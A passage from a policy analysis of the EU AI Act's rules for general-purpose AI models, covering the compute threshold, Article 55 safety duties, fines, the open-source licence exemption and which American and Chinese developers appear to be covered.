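That is about one-fifteenth of the 10^23 threshold. The published figure would fit the 98-billion-parameter version much better, since training it on two passes through the same data would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The downloadable model, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, therefore probably fails both parts of the Commission's test.

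The best evidence in the Act for treating protein-only models as general-purpose is that Annex XIII names "biological sequences" as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. Legislators clearly had biology in mind. But the annex concerns models that are already general-purpose, and the phrase would also fit a chatbot that can read DNA, so it doesn't show that a model that works only with proteins is general-purpose.

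The annex would help more at the next stage, when the Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. It refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, which suggests that the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models rather than the best chatbots. Designation would be plausible if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, but under the current guidelines it does not.

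The Commission could change this without new legislation, because the guidelines are only its own interpretation. Qureshi and colleagues want it to designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "generality" and revise the guidelines to match. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission can designate models that aren't general-purpose, or adding biological models to the EU's export controls. Without one of these changes, designation mainly concerns language, image and video models below the threshold, and a firm that makes only specialised scientific models is unlikely to have one designated.

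### The public list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to leave out a model still in training, but a weak reason to leave out one already on sale. The Commission does not appear to have published a list as of early December 2026.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission also would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. Without a list of covered models, outsiders have to use compute estimates and the companies' own statements to work out which firms are covered. They also can't tell whether any provider has successfully argued for an exception. A complete list would reveal an exception, because a well-known model with more than 10^25 FLOP would be missing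 from it.

### The four added duties

The provider's first duty under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) is to evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack.

The second obligation is to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release and use. The European Commission's list of these risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights. The Commission expects firms to continue this work for as long as the model exists, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions.

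Providers must also track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 requires them to report "without undue delay" but doesn't set a deadline in hours or days.

The last duty is to provide cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission says this is meant to prevent theft, misuse and widespread consequences if the model malfunctions. A model is classed as a systemic-risk model as soon as it crosses the threshold, so the provider needs this protection during training. The duty is harder to make sense of for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it after release.

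Under the Act, a provider has to notify the Commission and carry out these duties, but it doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

Article 55 doesn't define how much testing or protection is enough. The Code of Practice gives more detail, and a provider can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither must show that it complies by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. Providers that haven't signed the Code are expected to file a report on how they intend to comply.

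According to the law firm Steptoe, following the Code can simplify enforcement but does not definitively prove compliance. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of adherence for that chapter. For the first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. That arrangement ended when enforcement began in August 2026.

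The Safety and Security chapter requires two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes the provider's processes for keeping systemic risks at an acceptable level, and the provider must send it to the AI Office. The Model Report covers a particular model. The provider must prepare the report before releasing the model, submit it to the AI Office and keep it current.

The chapter also contains commitments on risk analysis, safety measures, cybersecurity and incident reporting. The risk assessment should be proportionate to the risks of the model and its intended use, so a provider can do somewhat less for a less dangerous model, but the provider must still show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

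Commitment 8 of the chapter deals with staff and organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how providers should carry it out. They must define and assign responsibility for four things:

- risk oversight;
- risk ownership;
- support and monitoring;
- assurance.

The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing resources to do the work, under the supervision of the company's management bodies. Providers must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The Framework must state who is responsible for what, so the AI Office can see whether the company has assigned people to carry out its procedures. The report compares these arrangements with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities.

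### Fines and restrictions

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Below that level the maximum is €15 million, so smaller companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover.

| Worldwide annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €15 million | 30% |
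| €100 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | 3% |

Steptoe reports that small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts, and that supplying misleading information carries a lower maximum fine. Neither rule appears in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the provision on fines for general-purpose models as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under that text, a small provider has to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

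The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, withholding information, refusing access to a model for evaluation or ignoring an order to correct a problem, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission weighs the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments under the Code. It must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond before it decides. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

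For a large company, losing access to the EU market could cost more than the fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that the AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall models in serious cases. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

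### Which costs are fixed and which grow

The legal texts show which work a provider must repeat for each model, but not how much money or staff compliance takes. The European Commission says that a provider must assess systemic risks separately for each model, but may be able to develop some mitigations once and use them for all its models. One Framework and one set of risk roles can also cover the whole company.

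| Work | What its cost mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Framework, risk roles, procedure for reporting incidents | Mostly fixed for each company |
| Evaluation, risk assessment, Model Report | Number and complexity of models |
| Tracking and investigating incidents | How many people use the models, and for what |
| Cybersecurity | Partly fixed, partly the number of sites and models |

Fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that the company-wide work takes 20 people at €200,000 a year each, or €4 million in total. A provider with €100 million in annual revenue would spend 4% of it on this work, and one with €10 billion would spend 0.04%. A company with five systemic-risk models could also spread the cost over all five.

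The argument about burden depends on the extra cost the Act causes. A leading developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities and secures their weights may mainly need to write more reports, while a company crossing the threshold for the first time may have to hire a team and set up testing from scratch.

Compliance would cost a firm just over the threshold more, relative to its training spending, than a firm far above it. At 400 trillion operations per second, the speed Meta achieved per chip with Llama 3.1, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. At €2 an hour, that comes to roughly €14 million, and the assumed €4 million for compliance would add more than a quarter. At 10^26 FLOP, the same €4 million would add about 3%. Including salaries, data and failed experiments would lower both percentages, but the firm just over the threshold would still have the higher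 one.

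## When an open licence exempts a model and when it does not

Many developers let anyone download their models' weights, and some call these models "open source". The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of the basic duties, mostly documentation. Several well-known open-weight licences do not qualify, and the exemption does not cover any systemic-risk model.

### Duties the exemption removes

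Under Articles 53(2) and 54(6), a qualifying provider does not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, or prepare information for companies that build on the model. A qualifying provider outside the EU also does not need an authorised representative there.

The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The policy has to cover opt-outs, by which rights holders exclude their works from text and data mining. The European Commission explains that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Legislators waived the documentation requirements because they considered a model transparent enough once its weights, architecture and usage information are public. They also expected open models to benefit research and the EU economy.

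The exemption saves a moderate amount of work. Without it, a provider that follows the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) keeps old versions of its documentation until ten years after the model's release and answers downstream companies' requests for information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. A company that can pay for a large training run can afford this. The waiver of the representative may matter more to a foreign developer, which then needs no one in the EU who answers to the AI Office.

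A systemic-risk model cannot use the open-source exemption, however open its licence, so the documentation duties and the requirement to have a representative still apply. Article 55, which contains the added safety duties, has no open-source exemption.

A provider can also lose the exemption after release if later updates take the model past the threshold. It must then meet the documentation duties it was exempt from, as well as the safety duties.

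### The Commission's tests

The exemption applies only if the licence gives everyone the right to access, use, modify and redistribute the model.

Access means anyone can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for safety reasons, but it may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It also may not use its intellectual property rights to restrict or charge for use. It can require credit, and it can require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same or similar terms. Recipients must be free to change the model and distribute their own versions.

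The European Commission also allows an open licence to prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria.

The guidelines give four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- use only for research or non-commercial purposes;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
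- restrictions that begin at a certain number of users, such as a requirement to get an additional licence;
- separate commercial licences for specific uses.

A provider also cannot claim the exemption if it makes money from access to the model, for example by charging for the weights or by using a dual licence that is free for academics but requires payment for commercial or large-scale use. The same applies if users must buy support to get the model, or if the model is available only on the provider's own website and users must pay or see advertisements. The Commission treats requiring personal data like requiring payment, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security.

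A developer that gives away the weights can still qualify for the exemption if it sells premium versions, extra tools or support, as long as the free model remains usable without them. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as monetisation. At the €2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs roughly €140,000, so a very small company could conceivably train a general-purpose model and benefit from this rule.

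Finally, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The usage information must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. The provider does not have to publish the training data.

### Apache 2.0 and MIT

The French developer Mistral AI released the base and fine-tuned versions of its Large 3 model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, according to its *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a survey of eight developers' terms, quotes Apache 2.0 as granting a royalty-free, irrevocable licence to reproduce, adapt and distribute the work. The licence sets no user threshold and doesn't limit what people can use the model for. It withdraws its patent licence from anyone who brings certain patent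 lawsuits, but this doesn't restrict ordinary use.

Large 3 appears to pass the other tests too. Mistral charges for API access ($0.50 per million input tokens at launch), but customers can download the same weights for free and run them elsewhere. It also published the model's basic architecture and worked with outside software projects so that others could run the model.

Mistral AI's legal information page, *Mistral Large 3.0*, classifies the model as a general-purpose AI model without mentioning systemic risk, and offers documentation for download. If that classification is right, Mistral did not have to provide the technical documentation covered by the open-licence exemption.

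The MIT licence is shorter and just as permissive. It allows people to use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the work if they keep the copyright and permission notices. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which also operates as Z.ai, uses it for the weights of GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6. The company required commercial users of an earlier model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, to register through a web form. The MIT licence has no such condition and meets the Commission's test.

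An open licence also makes it harder for a foreign developer to stay outside the AI Act by excluding the EU market. The plain MIT licence gives everyone the same rights, including people in the EU, so a developer that releases a systemic-risk model under it can't rely on the licence to stay outside the Act. If Zhipu added a ban on European use, the licence would no longer qualify as open.

Outsiders have to check each model's licence because developers change terms between releases. Alibaba required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a licence for Qwen2.5-72B, but released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0.

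### Meta's Llama licence

Meta lets most companies use and modify its Llama models commercially. But any company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 4's release must request a licence from Meta. This requirement closely matches the Commission's example of an additional licence triggered by user numbers, so Llama 4's licence does not exempt it.

The Commission's test depends on the terms of the licence, regardless of how many companies they affect. The threshold in Meta's licence therefore matters even though it affects only a handful of the largest technology companies. A European start-up could grow for years without needing Meta's permission. According to IntuitionLabs, the Llama 3.1 licence is nearly identical to Llama 4's. Meta also requires developers to display "Built with Llama", which by itself would probably count as acceptable attribution.

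Llama 4's licence also conflicts with the requirement that anyone must be able to obtain the model. For its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, Meta withholds the licence from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there.

This exclusion probably doesn't free Meta from the Act either, because European end users may still use products that contain the model. An American company could build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app in Germany. The Commission excuses the original developer only if the developer has also excluded integration into products intended for the EU, which Meta has not done.

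The Chinese company Tencent releases its Hunyuan models under a licence that states it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A Japanese company that put Hunyuan into an app for the German market would have no licence to do so, and under the Commission's guidelines it would probably become the model's provider.

### The licence for Mistral Large 4

Mistral's Large 4, launched in October 2026, has a modified MIT licence that Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists as "Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight". The licence allows people to use, modify, retrain and redistribute the model, including commercially (Cornelißen, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). However, companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, either directly or through an affiliate, need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use.

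A company runs such a business if outsiders can reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and have significant control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Companies don't need a separate licence if they build the model into a fixed function of a product or only forward requests to models that others run. Internal use is free. Cornelißen points out that the boundary is unclear for products in which customers can write almost any prompt.

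The licence almost certainly fails the Commission's test because it requires a separate commercial licence for a specific use, which is one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. The restriction also extends beyond hosting. According to Cornelißen, a European cloud company that sells access to other open models would need Mistral's permission even to use Large 4 in an unrelated commercial product. If Mistral charges for these licences, the arrangement also resembles the dual licensing that the Commission counts as monetisation.

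The Commission says a licence may restrict use of a model only through attribution, similar-terms and safety clauses. Mistral's clause protects its hosting business, so it would be hard to defend as a safety measure. Mistral could still argue that almost every user has all four rights and that the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts.

Even with a qualifying licence, Large 4 would not have been exempt at first, because the exemption requires public weights. Mistral launched the model on 6 October through its API only and promised the weights for the end of the month, according to *Introducing Mistral Large 4*. It published them on 29 October, 23 days after the model went on the market.

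Whether a modified MIT licence qualifies for the exemption depends on the modification. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) does not qualify, because it grants no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 probably qualifies. It requires companies above a certain size to display the model's name, which is closer to attribution, but lets them keep using the model on the same terms. Moonshot's licence for the later Kimi K3 does not qualify, because companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before commercial use.

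Mistral's flagship has therefore moved from a licence that qualifies for the exemption to one that doesn't. *Mistral Large 3* (Mistral AI, 2025) lists Large 3 as deprecated from 31 October 2026, with Large 4 as the replacement. Anyone who already has Large 3 can keep using it, because the Apache licence is irrevocable. Giving up the exemption probably made little difference to Mistral, since it already offered documentation for Large 3 and a French company doesn't need an EU representative.

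### "Open-weight" and "open-source"

Mistral described Large 3 as open-source when it released the weights. Liesenfeld (2025) called this "open-washing" in an article for the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are and is supported by the Dutch Research Council. He objected that Mistral had kept the training data secret, and argued that such releases draw attention away from more open projects such as Apertus, a Swiss model. The index's *Mistral Large 3* entry lists no information about the pre-training or fine-tuning data.

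The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires open-source AI to come with enough information about its training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer that releases only weights doesn't meet that standard.

The AI Act sets strict licence terms for its open-source exemption but requires much less disclosure about data. Mistral's Large 3 can therefore qualify for the exemption without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. Liesenfeld's criticism of Mistral also applies to the legislators, because they waived technical documentation for a developer that publishes weights but keeps its data private. The public summary of training content partly makes up for this.

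Without documented data, outsiders can't check whether the developer trained a model on benchmark questions, or properly check its copyright compliance. But anyone with enough hardware can run the weights and test what the model does, so Liesenfeld's further claim that nobody can truly evaluate a model's performance or test its compliance without such data is too strong.

Mistral described Large 4 more carefully, announcing it in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, agrees that the licence makes the model open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense. Press usage is less consistent, and Deutscher (2026) called the model open-source in the headline *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*. A hosting company would need a separate licence to sell access to the model.

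### How the licence and the threshold combine

A provider's duties depend on both the model's licence and whether the model is classified as having systemic risk. In this table, a licence qualifies only if the provider also meets the tests on payment and publication.

| Licence | Systemic risk | Documentation for authorities and downstream companies | EU representative, if the provider is foreign | Copyright policy and training summary | Article 55 safety duties |
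|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fails | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The licence affects a provider's duties only if the model is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it. Llama 3.1 405B is at almost four times the threshold, so Meta would have the same duties if it switched the model to the MIT licence. If Large 4 is below the threshold, Mistral has to write documentation because of the model's licence. If it is above the threshold, Mistral has both documentation and safety duties, and switching to Apache 2.0 would remove neither.

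### Safety duties for weights that anyone can download

Critics object that the Act makes open-weight developers responsible for models they no longer control. A company that offers its model only through an API can watch for misuse, block a customer and replace the model with a safer version. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't see how they use it or take it back.

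Large 4 illustrates this problem. Maier reports that Mistral noticed some misuse for cyberattacks in live traffic and is adjusting the model's safeguards. Mistral could see that traffic because the users were on a hosted service. Cornelißen notes that people who run the weights themselves will get the improved safeguards only if they install a new version. Someone planning an attack has no reason to do that.

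Supporters of the duties argue instead that because a developer can't undo the release, it must assess the risks beforehand. Mistral AI reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average across three sets of test prompts, the highest rate among the open models it compared. But Maier points out that anyone with the weights can remove the safety training by fine-tuning, and the refusal tests don't measure how easy that is. The developer of an open-weight model would have to test this before publishing the weights.

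Monitoring and recall achieve less after an open release, but a developer can evaluate its model before publishing the weights as easily as before launching an API. Also, if publishing the weights removed the safety duties, a company could avoid them even for its most dangerous model.

The Code of Practice deals with this mostly by adjusting individual measures for open-weight models. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the provider plans to release the model, and should withstand fine-tuning attacks, among other things. This is a demanding standard for downloadable weights, because people who run the model themselves can leave out a filter that checks prompts on the developer's servers. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable, though a user could still try to train the model on that material later.

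The Code also suggests releasing a model in stages, for example by keeping the weights private at first. Mistral did something similar with Large 4, although its announcements call the first three weeks a public preview and don't describe the delay as a safety measure.

After release, some of the monitoring methods in the Code work without access to users' conversations. A developer can:

- collect feedback and reports of incidents;
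- pay people who find flaws;
- watch software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of misuse;
- support outside research on the model.

These methods will miss much of the private misuse that an API provider might catch. But an open-weight developer can reasonably carry them out, and outside evaluators can study the weights directly.

If the risks become unacceptable, the AI Office's Code calls for providers to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". An open-weight developer can take down its download page and stop releasing new versions, but it can't delete other people's copies or, under Apache 2.0, revoke their right to use and share them. The Commission's power to order a recall has the same practical limit. The Code therefore calls for providers to leave a safety margin before release and to consider whether the risks could soon become unacceptable,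 precautions that matter much more when nobody can recall the model.

Under the Code's security commitment, a provider has to protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes them. A model is also exempt from the commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public, since a thief could download the more capable model instead.

If Large 4 were a systemic-risk model, Mistral might have been able to use this exemption even before release. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives Large 4 a score of 26 on its general index, behind two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which both score 32. But on the FrontierCode 2.0 programming test, Large 4 scores 19.7%, ahead of the same two models at 19.3% and 17.8%, so whether Mistral qualified could depend on which capabilities the AI Office compares. The exemption also covers closed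 models, so each stronger open-weight release reduces the security work that the Code requires of every developer whose model is weaker.

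## American and Chinese firms above the threshold

There is no official list of firms with a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The best public record comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on how developers train AI. It has identified 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Of the twelve developers that made them, seven are American, three are Chinese, one is Saudi and one, Mistral, is European.

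### The count by firm

Few developers publish their training compute, so the evidence for the 33 models varies. In the table below, "disclosed" means the developer published the total. "Estimated" means Epoch AI worked it out from facts such as the model's size, data, chips or cost. "Inferred" means Epoch AI relied on benchmark scores or the developer's hardware resources. For each non-European firm, the table gives the model with the best evidence.

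| Firm | Country | Models listed | Model with the best evidence | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimated from chips and training time |
| Google | US | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Estimated from hardware, partly inferred from benchmarks |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Estimated from the company's remarks on cost |
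| Meta | US | 2 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Disclosed |
| xAI | US | 2 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimated from chips, training time and company statements |
| Inflection AI | US | 2 | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Disclosed |
| NVIDIA | US | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Estimated from size and data |
| Z.ai | China | 2 | GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Estimated from size and data |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Estimated from size and data |
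| Huawei | China | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Estimated from size and data |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Estimated from size and data |

Every firm in the table has at least one model whose compute figure is based on more than inference, but the figures for many other models, including most of the others from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are only inferred.

The same dataset contains 33 models from 12 firms, so second-hand totals of 12 and of "more than 30" need not contradict each other. Counting only the estimates that Epoch AI labels "high-precision" leaves nine models from seven developers, none of which is OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Those three companies almost certainly belong on the list, but they publish too little about their training for outsiders to give a precise figure.

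Inferred compute figures are uncertain near the threshold. When a developer has disclosed nothing about a model's compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to the relationship between the two. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the test models had true totals slightly below 10^25 FLOP, and the method put both above it. For one of them, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The inferred figure of 1.6 × 10^25 for both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro is therefore weak evidence that either model exceeds the threshold. This uncertainty matters less for whether Anthropic and Google are covered, because each has several larger models.

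The dataset also counts models slightly differently from the AI Act. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that the dataset counts distinct training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it are one entry. This is close to the Commission's view that everything a provider does after the large pre-training run belongs to the same model. But the list of 33 has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built on a model at the level of GPT-4o. If they share a pre-training run with another entry, the number of models under the Act is a little below 33, but the number of firms is the same.

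The list, which stops in mid-2025, may also omit some models. Epoch AI found another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance.

Nearly every model on the list predates 2 August 2025 and so has the 2027 deadline, although OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI keep training new generations. A new OpenAI flagship would have to use less than half the compute of GPT-4, a model from 2023, to stay below the threshold. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's smaller models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below it, so a firm can have safety duties for some of its models but not others.

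Some of the other firms on the list may not bear the obligations. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the Act's presumption starts above that figure, so Inflection's classification depends on rounding. An error of 30% in the estimate for Aramco, an oil company, would change the result. Aramco also seems the least likely of the eleven firms to have placed its model on the EU market. Meta and NVIDIA both published weights that anyone in Europe could download, and their compute totals are well above the threshold. The American firms most clearly covered are therefore OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, although Meta and NVIDIA could have the longer deadline if they have trained nothing as large since.

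American firms made 26 of the 33 models above the threshold (79%), and Chinese firms made four (12%). Epoch AI found that over half of the models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP came from the United States and a quarter from China, and that the Chinese share had been growing. The systemic-risk obligations are therefore more concentrated on American companies than the basic obligations are.

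### Three Chinese firms with a large model and an uncertain European market

To look for Chinese models, Epoch AI searched two China-focused leaderboards and examined every model that scored higher than models known to be just below the threshold. It found ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Z.ai's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra.

The compute used to train the four Chinese models is better documented than that of most American models. Three of the four estimates are "high-precision", because the size of the model and of its dataset are known. But Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25, and GLM-4, at 1.2 × 10^25, are so close to the threshold that a 30% error could put them below it. GLM-4-Plus is further above, at 3.6 × 10^25, though its estimate is less precise. Doubao-pro is the only one of the four with a precise estimate that is well above the threshold.

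A model trained above the compute threshold brings these duties only if its provider has placed it on the EU market. ByteDance's Doubao and Huawei's Pangu mainly serve customers in China. Z.ai offered GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus as hosted services without publishing their weights, though it later published those of GLM-4.5. API access for a European customer, or integration into an app sold in the EU, could bring these models within the Act. Without evidence of either, it is less certain that ByteDance, Z.ai and Huawei have the duties than that they have trained models above the threshold.

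### The Chinese models that Europeans actually download

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba much more clearly supply models in the EU, because they publish the weights of their best-known models for anyone to download, and the Commission counts this as supplying a model there. But none of the three is on the list of firms above 10^25 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows why. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six operations per active parameter per token gives:

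6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's training compute is a third of the threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and place DeepSeek among the firms with systemic-risk obligations.

The chip-hours support the lower figure. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million hours of pre-training on NVIDIA's H800, an export version of the H100 with the same peak speed for this kind of work. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the training, so the relevant peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second. To reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to sustain 53% of their peak, whereas the formula implies about 17%. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At the 50% used in the Commission's own worked examples, the same chip-hours would come to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

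The developers' own figures allow the same calculation for later models:

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
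| Z.ai's GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 59% |
| Z.ai's GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |

Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion further tokens. The figure for K2.5 includes both rounds.

Compute outside pre-training could raise these totals, but probably not enough to change the result. If later training made up 20% of GLM-5's compute, the share Erben and colleagues reported for DeepSeek's R1, GLM-5 would reach 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate part of Qwen3's training data, and compute used to generate private synthetic data also counts. If a model with 72 billion parameters had generated five trillion tokens of that data, this would add 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing Qwen3's total to 5.5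 × 10^24.

All six models are therefore below the threshold on the published figures, even though they ranked among the strongest open-weight models at release. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to compute for such efficient models. When Epoch AI tested the accuracy of its estimates, it inferred 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP from DeepSeek-V2's benchmark scores, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

Z.ai has models on both sides of the threshold. GLM-4, from early 2024, took an estimated 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. GLM-4.5 came a year and a half later, took less than half as much, and is the better model. On these figures, Z.ai has only the basic duties for the models that Europeans can download, and its model most likely to be classed as a systemic risk is GLM-4, an old hosted model.

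The 2025 results may not hold for the newest Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4.1, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The totals in the table roughly doubled between DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5, and a further 50% increase would reach the threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens would use 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training alone, so almost any reinforcement learning would put it over the threshold. If later training again took 20% of the total, a model with 40 billion active parameters would reach the threshold with about 33 trillion pre-training tokens, fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen3.

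A Chinese developer whose open-weight model exceeds the compute threshold would find it hard to argue that the model is not on the EU market. In this respect, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are more exposed to the systemic-risk obligations than ByteDance or Huawei, although they have used less compute.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The list of Code of Practice signatories partly indicates which companies have accepted the duties, but not which companies are subject to them. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

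| Companies | Model above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's data | Position on the Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Yes | Signed in full |
| xAI | Yes | Signed Safety and Security only |
| Meta | Yes | Refused |
| NVIDIA, Inflection AI, Aramco | Yes | Not on the list |
| ByteDance, Z.ai, Huawei | Yes | Not on the list |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | No | Not on the list |
| Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI | No | Signed in full |

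No Chinese developer had signed. Four of the seven American firms in the data had signed at least the chapter on systemic risk, and they account for 21 of the 26 American models.

The European signatories include Mistral AI, LINAGORA and Pleias from France; Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany; Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb from Italy; and Dweve from the Netherlands. Of these, only Mistral has a model above 10^25 FLOP in the data. A company without a systemic-risk model takes on no safety duties by signing in full, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of such models.

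Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. In April 2026, the European Commission's page listed 28 full signatories. By September, eight of those were no longer listed, including Lawise, Humane Technology and Cyber Institute, and AI Studio Delta had joined. None of the eight had developed a model above the threshold, so the drop from 28 to 21 does not mean that frontier companies were leaving.

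Meta is the only large developer that publicly refused to sign the Code. According to Kroet, it argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong path on AI. The European Commission does list Meta as a signatory of a separate voluntary 2026 code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which supports a different part of the Act.

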